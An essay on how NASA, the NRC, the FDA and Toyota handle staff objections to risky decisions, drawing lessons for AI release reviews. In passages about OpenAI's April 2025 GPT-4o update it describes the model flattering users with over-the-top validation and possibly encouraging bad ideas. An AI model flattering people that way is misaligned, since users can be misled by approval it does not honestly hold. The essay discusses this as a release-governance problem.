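Until 2020, NASA called a formal dissent a "Dissenting Opinion". The same term also described everyday disagreements, and only the capital letters distinguished the two, so they sounded identical in a meeting. Two of NASA's senior councils considered this problem in April 2018, during a review of whether technical authority still met the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's intent. The memo on their decisions, NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), abbreviates the everyday kind as "do" and the formal kind as "DO". The review team had recommended guidelines on when a "do" should become a "DO". NASA's leaders chose instead to publicise the escalation path, make it quicker where appropriate, and teach staff about the process and their responsibility to use it. They also kept the technical authorities' separate funding and their full scope,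 which the team had proposed to narrow.

In August 2020 NASA renamed the process "Formal Dissent". It kept the existing procedure and added the expedited route. NASA's list of changes doesn't include a reason for the new name, but confusion between "do" and "DO" is a likely one. The old name still appears in parts of the handbook.

Three years later, Hyde and colleagues noted that NASA has no agency-wide definition of an informal dissent. They consider it an everyday event that a project should settle through prompt discussion, and they distinguish this healthy argument from "churn". Churn occurs most often when a programme has accepted a technical risk and people who strongly disagree keep pressing the issue without filing a dissent. It also occurs when someone waits too long to raise an objection, delays decisions by threatening to file, or continues to dispute the risk after filing and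 getting a ruling at a level they considered adequate.

This idea is useful to managers, who can tell a persistent critic to file a formal dissent or stop. It can also help the critic, because filing obliges someone to answer. It is harder on a person whose evidence improves after the ruling, since Hyde and colleagues make no exception for that case. OpenAI's Slack discussion of sycophancy might have qualified as churn at NASA, although the people in it had no way to file a formal dissent.

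It is unclear whether NASA's rules are still in force. The handbook was originally due to expire on 29 January 2025. NASA's list of directives later showed an expiry date of 30 June 2025, as did the copy in NASA Watch's *Someone Is Trying To Erase NASA's DEIA Directives. Here They Are* (2025). NASA (2021) issued version F of the spaceflight rules, NPR 7120.5F, with an expiry date of August 2026, but reissued it in December 2024 as a one-year interim directive. According to NASA's list of interim directives, the agency then extended it to 31 January 2026 because version G was still awaiting approval.

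All of these dates have passed. The dissent process applied to spaceflight projects until at least the end of January 2026, but it is unclear whether NASA has since adopted version G or extended version F again. NASA showed little sign of wanting to drop the system, and in August 2025 it issued a new interim directive on the health and medical technical authority.

### Would "this feels off" be admissible?

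Under NASA's handbook, a dissent must rest on "a clear and sound rationale" and not on "vague or unyielding opposition". *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), NASA's training slides for the original process, required a "sound rationale" and ruled out only "unyielding opposition". NASA has since added the words "clear" and "vague", which make the test harder to meet for people with unquantified concerns who cannot yet explain what worries them.

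A rationale need not include a number. Goddard's standard sounds stricter, because Hyde and colleagues call the process "data-driven" and expect the dissenter to bring a "well-supported argument". If a manager took "data-driven" to mean measurements, a dissenter at Goddard would face the same demand that Roger Boisjoly could not meet the day before the Challenger launch. But the standard may be less strict than that, since Hyde and colleagues elsewhere ask only for a "clear rationale" and make the technical authority responsible for gathering the data.

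Suppose a tester had used NASA's process to object to HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but had said only that it felt off. The tester and the product manager could hardly have written a joint statement, because the manager would not have known what to accept or dispute. The tester could not have described any consequences, and might have had nothing to recommend except waiting. NASA names nobody to screen dissents for vagueness, so the tester might still have got a hearing, but would almost certainly have lost.

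The same tester would have done better by naming the over-the-top validation that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had noticed. Both sides could then have agreed that HH had done this in certain conversations, that users in the A/B test liked HH, and that no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy. The tester would have argued that the A/B test could not show whether HH was safe to release, and that someone might act on bad advice. The manager could have replied that users preferred HH and that OpenAI could withdraw it within a day or so if anything went wrong. The tester might have recommended spending two days comparing how HH and the existing model responded to a set of bad ideas. A more senior manager would then have had a clear question to decide, even though nobody yet knew how often HH flattered people.

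Boisjoly and Rodney Rocha, the engineer who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, would both have met the standard, since each could give reasons for his worry. They would have received a hearing and an answer, but perhaps nothing more. NASA's dissent rules do not specify which side has to prove its case, so a senior manager could still have asked Boisjoly to prove that the seals would fail.

Requiring a clear rationale is reasonable, because a manager cannot answer an objection that has no content. But experienced people often notice that something is wrong before they can explain it, and they may not work out the explanation before launch. Expertise in a chatbot's manner is also harder to establish than expertise in rubber seals, so a manager could more easily dismiss the objector as unqualified.

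At Goddard, a technical authority helps the dissenter before and after filing. For a chatbot, an experienced colleague could go through the transcripts with the tester, pick out the answers that caused the unease and work out what they have in common. The colleague would need time to do this and a manager who is not responsible for the release date. If an AI company adopted NASA's standard without providing such a person, many of its testers' concerns would probably be rejected as too vague.

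## What happened when NASA's experts objected to a flight?

NASA's rules entitle dissenters to a hearing and an answer, but the value of this depends on who answers and when. Three disputes since the loss of Columbia went very differently. In 2006 NASA's safety chief and chief engineer voted against a Shuttle launch, and the Administrator overruled them. In the summer of 2024 engineers argued for weeks over whether Boeing's faulty Starliner capsule could safely bring two astronauts home. Before the Artemis II flight around the Moon in 2026, former astronauts challenged the heat shield, but they were outside the programme and had no right to use its dissent process.

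### Two votes against Discovery

In June 2006 NASA was preparing Discovery for STS-121, the second Shuttle mission after the Columbia accident. On the previous flight, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off a large ramp on the fuel tank, and NASA had since removed that ramp. The most dangerous foam left was on 37 smaller "ice-frost ramps", which kept ice from forming on the brackets beneath them. The piece that hit Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds. The largest piece NASA had seen come off an ice-frost ramp weighed about a tenth of a pound (45 g), but computer models allowed for pieces twice that weight. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), a piece that heavy could do catastrophic damage if it broke away at the worst time and place.

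Engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", which NASA classed as an unacceptable risk. No Shuttle had flown with a system in that category before. But "probable" described the risk over about 100 flights with the same ramps, and NASA planned only about 17 more. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic strike, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent over 100 flights, 16 per cent over 17, and 1 per cent on the next flight alone. An official could therefore accept the rating and still think one flight a reasonable risk.

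Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before launching. Both voted "no-go" at the flight readiness review, a two-day meeting that ended on 17 June. Most managers preferred to launch and fix the ramps two or three missions later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, many of them did not want to make more than one major change to the tank without flying it. NASA also had no replacement ready, because a new ramp design had failed in the wind tunnel.

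Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator, sat through the review and decided to launch. He explained why that weekend, in remarks that Kelly (2006) collected in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*. He argued that a foam strike would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, where the crew could attempt repairs or wait on the International Space Station for rescue. He acknowledged a risk to the programme, and said he would not want to continue it after another major accident. But the Shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA could not finish the station by then without taking some of that risk. "Advisers advise," he said of O'Connor and Scolese, adding that NASA would not need an administrator if every launch required unanimous agreement.

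The two objectors accepted the decision for much the same reason. O'Connor thought that foam might make a hole too bad to repair, and he considered the risk of losing the vehicle unacceptable. But he did not think the risk to the crew was unacceptable, because the station could support nine people until help came. He conceded that the plan had a weak point, since a rescue Shuttle would have had to launch with the same ramps.

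Scolese and O'Connor both signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, the document with which senior managers approve a launch, but each crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and added a handwritten note. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he would not appeal because the station could shelter the crew. O'Connor wrote something similar but added that he did concur with proceeding.

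O'Connor admitted that this looked contradictory. On 19 June, Harwood (2006), in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*, reported that the pair did not oppose the launch, and two days later he reported that they had. Both stories were fair. O'Connor believed that the Administrator could accept this risk but the Shuttle programme could not do so on its own authority, and he voted no-go partly to make sure that Griffin had to decide. A dissent at the review would normally have led to another review at a higher level, but Griffin was already present, so he accepted the risk there. NASA did not issue its formal dissent rules until nine months later, but the certificate already recorded who objected, why, and why they would not take the matter further. Together with Griffin's public explanation, this record comes close to a reasoned override.

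Discovery launched on 4 July and brought its crew home safely.

### Starliner's summer of meetings

Starliner took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on 5 June 2024, on a test flight that NASA expected to last eight to 14 days. As the capsule approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward to dock. Controllers got four of them working again. NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should return in Starliner or wait for a capsule built by SpaceX. On 24 August it chose to bring Starliner back empty, because engineers still could not predict how the thrusters would behave. Starliner landed two weeks later, and the astronauts returned in March 2025.

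NASA decided as the doubters had wanted, and its officials described the debate as orderly and the decision as unanimous. Steve Stich managed the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for Starliner. He told reporters that there had been some tension but that he would not call the meetings heated, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*.

The investigation report that NASA released in February 2026 is much harsher. Its organisational findings draw on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Several brought up the conduct of the meetings without prompting, and The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes one who recalled yelling. The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided how the crew would return. Some interviewees thought that forceful people in the programme and at Boeing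 were lobbying rather than analysing data, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some also felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal before the Challenger launch.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the investigators say that NASA's technical authorities, whose job includes helping to pass other people's objections up the hierarchy, also felt undervalued or ignored, as did staff from the space station programme and flight operations. Many people thought the programme's leaders had decided to bring the crew home on Starliner before hearing everyone. One interviewee remembered colleagues asking why they should bother, since "he's driving in one direction and that's what he wants". It took what the investigators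 call "governance intervention" to ensure that engineers did more analysis before the final decision. The quotations do not show how many of the 66 shared these views, but the views quoted differ greatly from Stich's description.

It is unclear whether anyone filed a formal dissent. Rumours of formal dissents circulated in August 2024, but NASA officials said the agency had not yet made a decision to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, then NASA's safety chief, said most people just wanted more data. Neither The Space Review's account of the investigation nor the passage in Roberto mentions a formal dissent, and if the final decision was unanimous, nobody would have had reason to file one against it.

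The officials' reply points to a gap in the process, which is that nobody can formally dissent until there is a decision to object to. For weeks the programme's leaders appeared to favour returning the crew on Starliner but had not formally decided to, so an engineer who disagreed could argue at every meeting and still have nothing to appeal. Someone could have challenged NASA's earlier decision to accept the risk of further thruster trouble before putting astronauts aboard. Thrusters had failed on both previous test flights, and the investigators concluded that NASA accepted the risk without resolving the underlying overheating problem.

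A dissenter also needs to know who is in charge. Charlie Precourt, a former Shuttle commander, sits on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress. The panel found that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" once Starliner had docked, which would have brought in the safety office. Because NASA did not, Precourt said, "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for too long. As a result, he said, some people thought their task was to prove Starliner safe for the crew, when he thought they should have ruled it out until engineers knew how to keep the failures from recurring (Gizmodo, *Safety Panel Calls Out NASA for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*). SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports that the investigators also found overlapping roles among the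 Commercial Crew Program, the station programme and Boeing.

Things improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key people and senior leaders recognised that they should have stepped in sooner. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator by the time the report came out, classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious kind. In a letter to staff, covered by the independent news site NASASpaceflight (2026), he criticised NASA for initially letting the programme investigate itself and wrote that bad decisions and leadership worried him more than the hardware. The report made 61 recommendations, and the safety panel separately asked NASA to require prompt declarations of mishaps and close calls. Starliner's next flight, without a crew, still had no date in June 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

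### Artemis II and its outside critics

In 2022 NASA's Artemis I mission flew an Orion capsule around the Moon without a crew, and the capsule came back with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield's outer material, Avcoat, should char and wear away gradually. NASA concluded that the Avcoat had cracked because it was not permeable enough to let out the gas that built up inside it. The Artemis II capsule already had its heat shield, which was even less permeable. NASA kept that shield and changed the re-entry path to avoid the heating that had caused the cracks.

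Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher who left NASA in 2019, thought this reckless. Scientific American reported that he objected to putting a crew on the new path before NASA had tried it without one. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had served on a review team that NASA appointed to examine the problem, also had serious doubts. Neither man worked on the Artemis programme, so NASA did not have to give them the joint statement, ruling and right of appeal that its own engineers could ask for.

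Isaacman invited both to a three-hour meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January 2026, which he said was meant to gauge dissenting opinions. Olivas came away satisfied. He told Wattles (2026, *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*) that NASA's engineers had compared their computer model's predictions with laboratory tests, and that the model had also reproduced the conditions in which the first shield cracked. He still expected the new shield to crack and accepted that the model could not predict how cracks would grow, but he no longer thought that this endangered the crew.

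Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, described the same meeting very differently. He wrote that Isaacman opened it by declaring the decision final. Camarda had had one day to read hundreds of technical pages, and he was not allowed to present his case. His main objection was that the model could indicate where a crack might start, whereas the danger was that cracks would grow until chunks broke off. He also pointed to a NASA chart in which 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first burst of heating. NASA had blamed the later part of the re-entry, so changing the path might not help much. But a retired researcher whom Camarda had brought along had built a more complete model of the kind he wanted, and it could not predict the loss of chunks either.

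Paul Hill, who chaired the review team, thought the critics did not fully understand the problem. His own experts had needed weeks to understand it, even with help from NASA's engineers. Olivas accepted the decision after the meeting but Camarda did not, although Stahl's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026) gives the impression that both former astronauts did.

NASA had decided more than a year earlier, after a long investigation and Hill's review, to fly the shield as it was, and disagreement from retired experts did not oblige it to start again. But if Camarda's account is right, NASA used the meeting to explain its decision, while he had expected it to consider his objections. Such a meeting could change a critic's mind, as it did with Olivas, but was unlikely to change NASA's decision. Isaacman said the meeting had only reaffirmed his confidence.

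The programme may have had a much earlier chance to heed its engineers' concerns about the heat shield. NASA's earlier design held the Avcoat in a honeycomb, but after a test flight in 2014 the agency switched to large blocks, which were easier to make. Camarda claims that engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center filed a dissenting opinion against the switch and that programme leaders dismissed it. He does not describe the engineers' case or say whether they appealed, and NASA had reasons for the change, since the honeycomb version had cracked during manufacture. If he is right, the most important objection came while the design was still fairly easy to change, whereas the next capsule already had its shield by the time Artemis I revealed the damage.

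### What a safe landing proves

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and brought its four astronauts home on 10 April. Concluding from this that Camarda was wrong would be *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could have known when they made it. Camarda had told Wattles before the flight that the crew would probably return safely, and he was afraid that NASA would then take its way of making decisions to be sound. Olivas, who disagreed with him about the flight, shared that worry, saying "when we get lucky, sometimes we trade that for being good".

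One safe landing is weak evidence that a flight's critics were wrong. In an invented example, critics put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 100, managers put it at 1 in 1,000, and an observer thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right. After a safe landing, the observer should lower the chance that the critics are right from 50 per cent to 49.8 per cent. After 17 safe flights in a row, it would still be 46 per cent.

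The same caution applies when managers side with the doubters. Starliner landed safely without its crew, but a thruster on the crew capsule failed on the way down and left a single spare. The investigators concluded that a crew aboard would have died if the spare had failed too. Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, so a sceptic could say that NASA had kept them in space for months unnecessarily. Stich found it hard to watch the successful landing, but he still thought NASA had made the right decision with what it knew.

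Physical evidence from a flight can be more informative than a safe landing. In Discovery's case, Camarda maintains that foam from the ice-frost ramps came off during the launch and just missed the left wing. If so, the flight gave some support to O'Connor and Scolese's worry even though nobody was hurt. For Artemis II, the evidence is the condition of the heat shield. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* quotes Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, predicting before re-entry that the shield might lose some char but much less than on Artemis I. Wattles and Stahl both wrote before the landing, so they could not report the shield's condition afterwards. The crew's safe return would not settle whether NASA had explained the cracks correctly. Light damage would support its explanation, while large cavities would support Camarda's criticism of it.

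An AI company that launches a model over an objection could make the same kind of comparison. If a tester has predicted that the model will encourage bad ideas, the company can look for that in conversations after the launch. It would learn very little from a first week without reported problems.

### Leadership in the room

By 2024 NASA had a more elaborate process than in 2006, with written dissent rules and separately funded technical authorities, yet the argument over Starliner was much worse than the one over Discovery. The obvious difference is that Griffin attended the review while the decision was still open, heard the objectors directly, and took responsibility for the decision. Isaacman said that during Starliner's flight, leadership failed at several levels of NASA, including that of the Administrator, then Bill Nelson. Isaacman faced his own critics over Artemis II, but only after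 NASA had made its decision.

O'Connor and Scolese were among NASA's most senior officials, so Griffin could not have ignored their votes without a scandal, especially three years after the Columbia accident. A junior engineer with the same worry might have had a harder time. The disagreement was also unusually easy to settle because everyone at the review thought the risk to the crew was acceptable, whereas Starliner's engineers were arguing about whether its two astronauts might die.

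The formal structure was still of some use in 2024. The technical authorities felt ignored, but the extra analysis did take place, and NASA eventually made the cautious choice. The authorities' independence may have helped, although it is unclear from the investigators' phrase "governance intervention" who intervened or how. A written process can give objectors a way past a manager who will not listen, but it cannot ensure that the person at the next level turns up.

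## How do nuclear and drug regulators answer objections from their own staff?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies who must answer an objection from its staff, and it has two formal channels for raising one. Staff use *non-concurrence* to disagree with a draft document, and a *differing professional opinion* to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC created the channel for differing professional opinions in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and added non-concurrence in 2006. It has surveyed and audited both channels, whereas NASA keeps no central record of its dissents.

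### An objection that travels with the draft

Before the NRC issues a letter or report, everyone on a set list must agree to the draft. Under the rules in NRC (2020), anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse, normally after trying to resolve the disagreement informally. They give their reasons in Section A of Form 757, along with the likely effect on the agency's work and any alternatives they propose. Their supervisor comments in Section B. The agency answers in Section C, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow its reasoning.

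The executive one level above the manager who will sign the document answers the objection. A coordinator summarises the issues and asks the objector to correct the summary. The completed form then goes to everyone on the list, including people who have already approved the draft, who may withdraw their approval. Because they can all read the objection in the objector's own words, it does not weaken as it passes up through management, unlike the Shuttle engineers' objections.

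Managers normally don't sign the document until the objection has been answered. A manager who needs to sign sooner, which the NRC expects to be rare, must first consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both channels. There is no fixed time limit for the answer. Managers work to the document's due date, but they should extend it if the objection needs more time, and they may not blame the objector for the delay.

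A launch review could borrow most of this. If the proposal to release HH, OpenAI's sycophantic update, had included such a form, every approver would have seen the testers' objection, and a named executive would normally have had to answer it before the rollout.

NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025), a completed Form 757, records an objection by four staff members, one of them a branch chief, to a letter drafted by managers. The letter answered a question from GE-Hitachi about how to interpret the NRC's rules for the BWRX-300, a new reactor design. The dispute concerned the meaning of "safe shutdown", though the NRC has blacked out most of the technical detail. The four argued that the letter contradicted an interpretation the agency had applied for 50 years, that it could affect reactors across the industry, and that such a change required formal rulemaking. They suggested that the company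 could ask for an exemption instead.

Of the three supervisors who commented, one had no responsibility for the letter, one was among the objectors, and the third wrote only that he had read and understood the objection. Greg Bowman, the executive responsible for answering, got help from an expert in the NRC's research office. He replied on 14 July 2025, 89 days after the date on the form. He concluded that the regulations allowed more flexibility than the industry had been using, and left the letter unchanged. He did not examine the past cases in detail, because companies may have their own reasons for exceeding the NRC's requirements. The four still refused to concur. They were overruled, but a named executive had given them his reasons, and the NRC published a redacted version of the whole exchange.

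### Challenging a settled position

Any NRC employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, whether or not they worked on the disputed document. Under the current rules (NRC, 2023), a panel, normally of three people, investigates. The objector can suggest members, and one of the three should come from that list. The chair normally comes from a different office, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel should disregard the objector's qualifications and motives, whereas NASA expects dissenters to be competent in the subject. The NRC's rule would help someone who is a good judge of a chatbot's tone but has no formal credentials.

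The NRC's panel is independent but only advises. The decision normally belongs to the head of the office that produced the disputed document, who has a stake in the answer and must explain the decision in writing. The Department of Energy, which modelled its process partly on the NRC's, has a safeguard against this conflict of interest. According to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison of federal dissent channels by the Project On Government Oversight, a decision-maker there needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations. NRC employees can instead appeal the decision, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career official, but contractors cannot.

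The NRC allows 135 working days, or about six months, to reach a decision: 10 to screen the filing, 10 to attempt an informal settlement, 10 to set up the panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the decision itself. The employee then has 15 working days to appeal, and the ruling can take another 77. An employee who appeals may therefore wait more than ten months even if everyone meets these deadlines, which the NRC treats as goals and can extend. Managers can act sooner if the objection appears to involve an immediate danger to the public.

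The 2023 revision added two shortcuts. In "rapid resolution", the programme's manager brings the objector and the decision-maker together before any panel meets, and the objector can withdraw the filing if they agree on a way forward. A "tiger team", drawn from a list of experts across the agency, can quickly assess how urgent and complex an objection is, whether it repeats an old one, and who should sit on the panel. The NRC also extended its time goal from 120 days to 135 working days, or about 190 calendar days, which is closer to the 200 to 300 days that POGO found most cases took between 2005 and 2013.

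Few people use either channel. Between 2010 and 2018, NRC staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three differing professional opinions a year. It is unclear how many of these filings changed anything. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, recommended that the agency start tracking which filings "made a positive difference", so presumably it had not been. POGO described changed or clarified policies as "not uncommon" results. In 2019, for instance, an employee objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel, lost, and appealed. The executive director thanked him and wrote that the NRC had made or would make several important changes to its processes as a result.

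### The price of objecting

The NRC's non-concurrence process was disorganized at first. For the Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010), auditors interviewed 43 people who had filed or handled an objection and found that 70 per cent misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some filers thought the process had succeeded if managers considered their view, while some of the managers who signed the documents thought it was enough that someone had raised it. Nobody had kept track of the forms, so the auditors searched the agency's records. They found 20 and suspected there were more.

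Some filers told the auditors that their performance ratings had dropped because they had objected. The auditors found three people whose ratings fell in the period after they filed, but nothing in the appraisals connected the lower ratings to the objections. This is weak evidence either way, because a manager who punished an objector would be unlikely to record it, and some people's ratings fall in any year.

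Later surveys found widespread fear of reprisal, especially among people who had used the channels. According to POGO, 75 per cent of those who answered a 2013 survey of non-concurrence users said they received a worse rating as a result. In 2016, every respondent to a survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences, such as changed duties or exclusion from meetings. Staff file about three such opinions a year, so that survey can have covered only a handful of people, and the most aggrieved may have been the most likely to reply. But in an agency-wide survey in 2015, 20 per cent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

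Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's four regions, filed a differing professional opinion. In 2017 he wrote that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs" and had suggested that managers who submitted them damaged the staff's trust.

The NRC has held nuclear plants to a higher standard than it met itself. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the NRC's 2012 staff survey with one from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The NRC had kept that reactor shut into 2004, even after it was repaired, because its owner had made too little progress in restoring the company's safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70 per cent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. At the NRC, 69 per cent were willing to use the formal channels, and 61 per cent thought people could take the truth up the chain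 of command without fear. Lochbaum concluded that the other 39 per cent believed they could not, but some of them may have been unsure.

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two channels and noticed that the complaints differed by role. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the process was effective, while those who had to rule on them mostly thought it took too much work. He called this the project's biggest challenge, because the NRC had to improve the process while spending fewer hours on it. He proposed letting anyone eligible continue to file, but giving managers quicker ways to deal with minor or repeated objections. He expected the greatest benefit from having someone skilled in handling conflict, such as an ombudsman, coach both sides and check afterwards how satisfied they were.

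Seven years later, former NRC officials were still asking for much the same. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) drew on a workshop and interviews with former commissioners, managers and staff. The participants valued the channels, and one former branch chief said that many significant concerns might otherwise have gone unaddressed. But they also described cases that dragged on for years, sometimes because managers lacked the technical knowledge to settle them. Lutz and Cole urged the NRC to spend less effort on objections with little bearing on safety. The agency was already developing a tool to assess how much each objection mattered.

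The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which published the recommendations, wants faster reactor licensing, and many of the participants had faced objections themselves. They also recommended that the NRC ask people who file a differing professional opinion to confirm a summary of their concern, which the 2023 rules already require. Their main proposal, to have managers sort objections by seriousness, is sensible for paperwork disputes but riskier for an unquantified concern. The objector and the manager may disagree about how serious the problem is, in which case the manager's sorting settles the dispute before anyone investigates it.

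### Eteplirsen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar process for disputes over medicines. A dissenter in its drug centre takes an objection up level by level, much as at NASA, and an advisory panel examines it once it reaches the centre's director. An ombudsman can send an urgent case straight to the panel. Harrison notes that an FDA decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

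The best-known dispute concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this fatal disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects their muscles. Sarepta, the manufacturer, based its case for approval mainly on a trial with 12 boys. In another small study, the drug raised average dystrophin from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level after 48 weeks. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease early if it improves a laboratory measure enough to be "reasonably likely" to help patients. The dispute was over whether such a small rise qualified.

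In April 2016 a committee of outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that it did not. The FDA's own reviewers also opposed approval. In July Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, overrode them and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, head of the office responsible for the review, appealed four days later. An agency-wide review board, chaired by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, heard the case. The board criticised Woodcock's unusually early involvement and noted that she had signalled her support for approval before the reviewers finished their work. It also warned that approving a drug on such thin evidence could discourage companies from doing better research.

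The board could only advise the Commissioner, Robert Califf. On 16 September he deferred to Woodcock's judgement and her authority to decide. The FDA approved eteplirsen three days later and required Sarepta to run a further trial.

Unger was better placed than most dissenters, because the FDA ruled on his appeal within two months, held back the approval until then, and published the arguments on both sides. Unlike Roger Boisjoly the night before the Challenger launch, he also had measurements and a rule that the company had to prove its case. He lost anyway, because the measurements could not show how much dystrophin a boy needs to benefit. Califf left that judgement to Woodcock, whose decision was under appeal. This was defensible, since she had decades of experience in drug regulation, and a commissioner who decided the science afresh in every dispute would be doing the drug centre's job.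 But an appeal offers an objector little if the commissioner rules mainly on who had the authority to make the original decision.

FDA officials can also override their reviewers to be stricter. In May 2025 the reviewers recommended approving Novavax's Covid vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre responsible for vaccines, limited approval to people over 65 and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. Memos that the agency released later that year set out the reviewers' case and his reasons for rejecting it, so outsiders could judge, as with eteplirsen, whether he had answered their arguments.

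### Are few successes a sign of failure?

POGO examined dissent channels at six agencies, including the NRC, NASA, the State Department and the FDA's drug centre, and found few public cases in which a dissent had led to change or serious reconsideration. Staff seldom used most of the channels, and many considered them a waste of time or feared retaliation. Channels that require the agency to reach a conclusion were slower than those that only inform its leaders, but much more likely to produce identifiable changes.

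Some successes will be missing from the public record, because the State Department keeps recent dissents secret and NASA's are scattered among its centres. The people involved may also disagree about what counts as a success. In 2013 José Garzón, an officer at the US Agency for International Development, used its dissent channel to point out how few Hispanic staff it employed. He felt that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". But Donald Steinberg, then the agency's deputy administrator, told POGO that the agency had responded by changing a hiring standard that screened out applicants without a master's degree, a disproportionate number of whom came from minorities.

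Formal dissents are also an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. NRC staff settle many disputes in conversation, and Harrison considered their number impossible to measure. Objections that managers find convincing will often succeed at that stage, so the formal channel gets the ones they have already rejected. One would therefore expect a low success rate even if managers judged objections well and the channel worked well. A high success rate might mean that managers ignored good objections until staff raised them formally. A formal channel may also make managers more willing to listen earlier. Steinberg remembered only one use of his agency's channel, but he saw more people bring problems directly to his office after he announced it.

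The senior NRC staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep both channels even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views and get an answer. That is a good reason to have a channel, but it would also justify keeping one that never worked. Filing takes months and may damage a career, so staff will stop filing if they think the answer is always no, and the NRC would then miss the objections that are right.

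An agency could learn more by checking whether each answer addressed the actual objection and arrived while the decision could still change. It could compare filers' later ratings and assignments with those of similar colleagues, which would be a fairer test of reprisal than asking the filers. It could also review old dissents to see who was right. The four people who objected to the GE-Hitachi letter predicted consequences for reactors across the industry, and in five years the NRC could check whether they occurred.

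## When does authority to stop the line work?

*Stop-the-line authority* is the right of any worker to halt an operation immediately when something looks wrong. Toyota's andon cord is the best-known example. A Toyota assembly worker who reports a problem usually has help within a minute, while the NRC allows about six months for a decision on a differing professional opinion. Hospitals and oil companies have tried to copy Toyota's approach, with mixed results.

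### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Pulling the cord in a Toyota factory alerts a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem remains unsolved after a certain time. Many people believe that one pull stops the line, and Toyota UK's own web page, *Andon*, describes the cord as halting production automatically. A member of staff explained the actual procedure when a reader questioned that description.

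Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's description of the *andon* cord, named after the Japanese word for a paper lantern. A worker who notices something abnormal pulls the cord or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a large board. A supervisor hurries to that station while the line keeps moving towards the next "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends. If they solve the problem before then, the supervisor pulls the cord again and the line never stops.

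They have between 5 and 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. The Systems Thinker (2010) gives a figure of about a minute, and adds that a stop begins an escalation that can eventually bring the plant manager to the spot. The worker therefore never has to decide whether to go over the supervisor's head.

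Toyota also keeps each stop small. At the fixed position everyone is between tasks, so nobody leaves a job half done and perhaps forgets a bolt. Flinchbaugh's *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System* explains that a plant of this kind divides its line into segments of 20 to 40 workstations and keeps a few spare cars between segments. When one segment stops, the segments on either side can keep working through the spare cars. Liker and Meier put these buffers at no more than about ten minutes in total, so a long stop would still spread to other segments.

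Published figures for how often workers pull the cord differ. In February 2007 the BBC reported 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites the same plant's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 a day, or two to three pulls per car. The counts may cover different years or different parts of the plant, but pulls are routine on either figure. The Lean Enterprise Institute says many companies treat the cord as an emergency button to be used rarely, whereas on a Toyota line an alarm is nearly always sounding somewhere.

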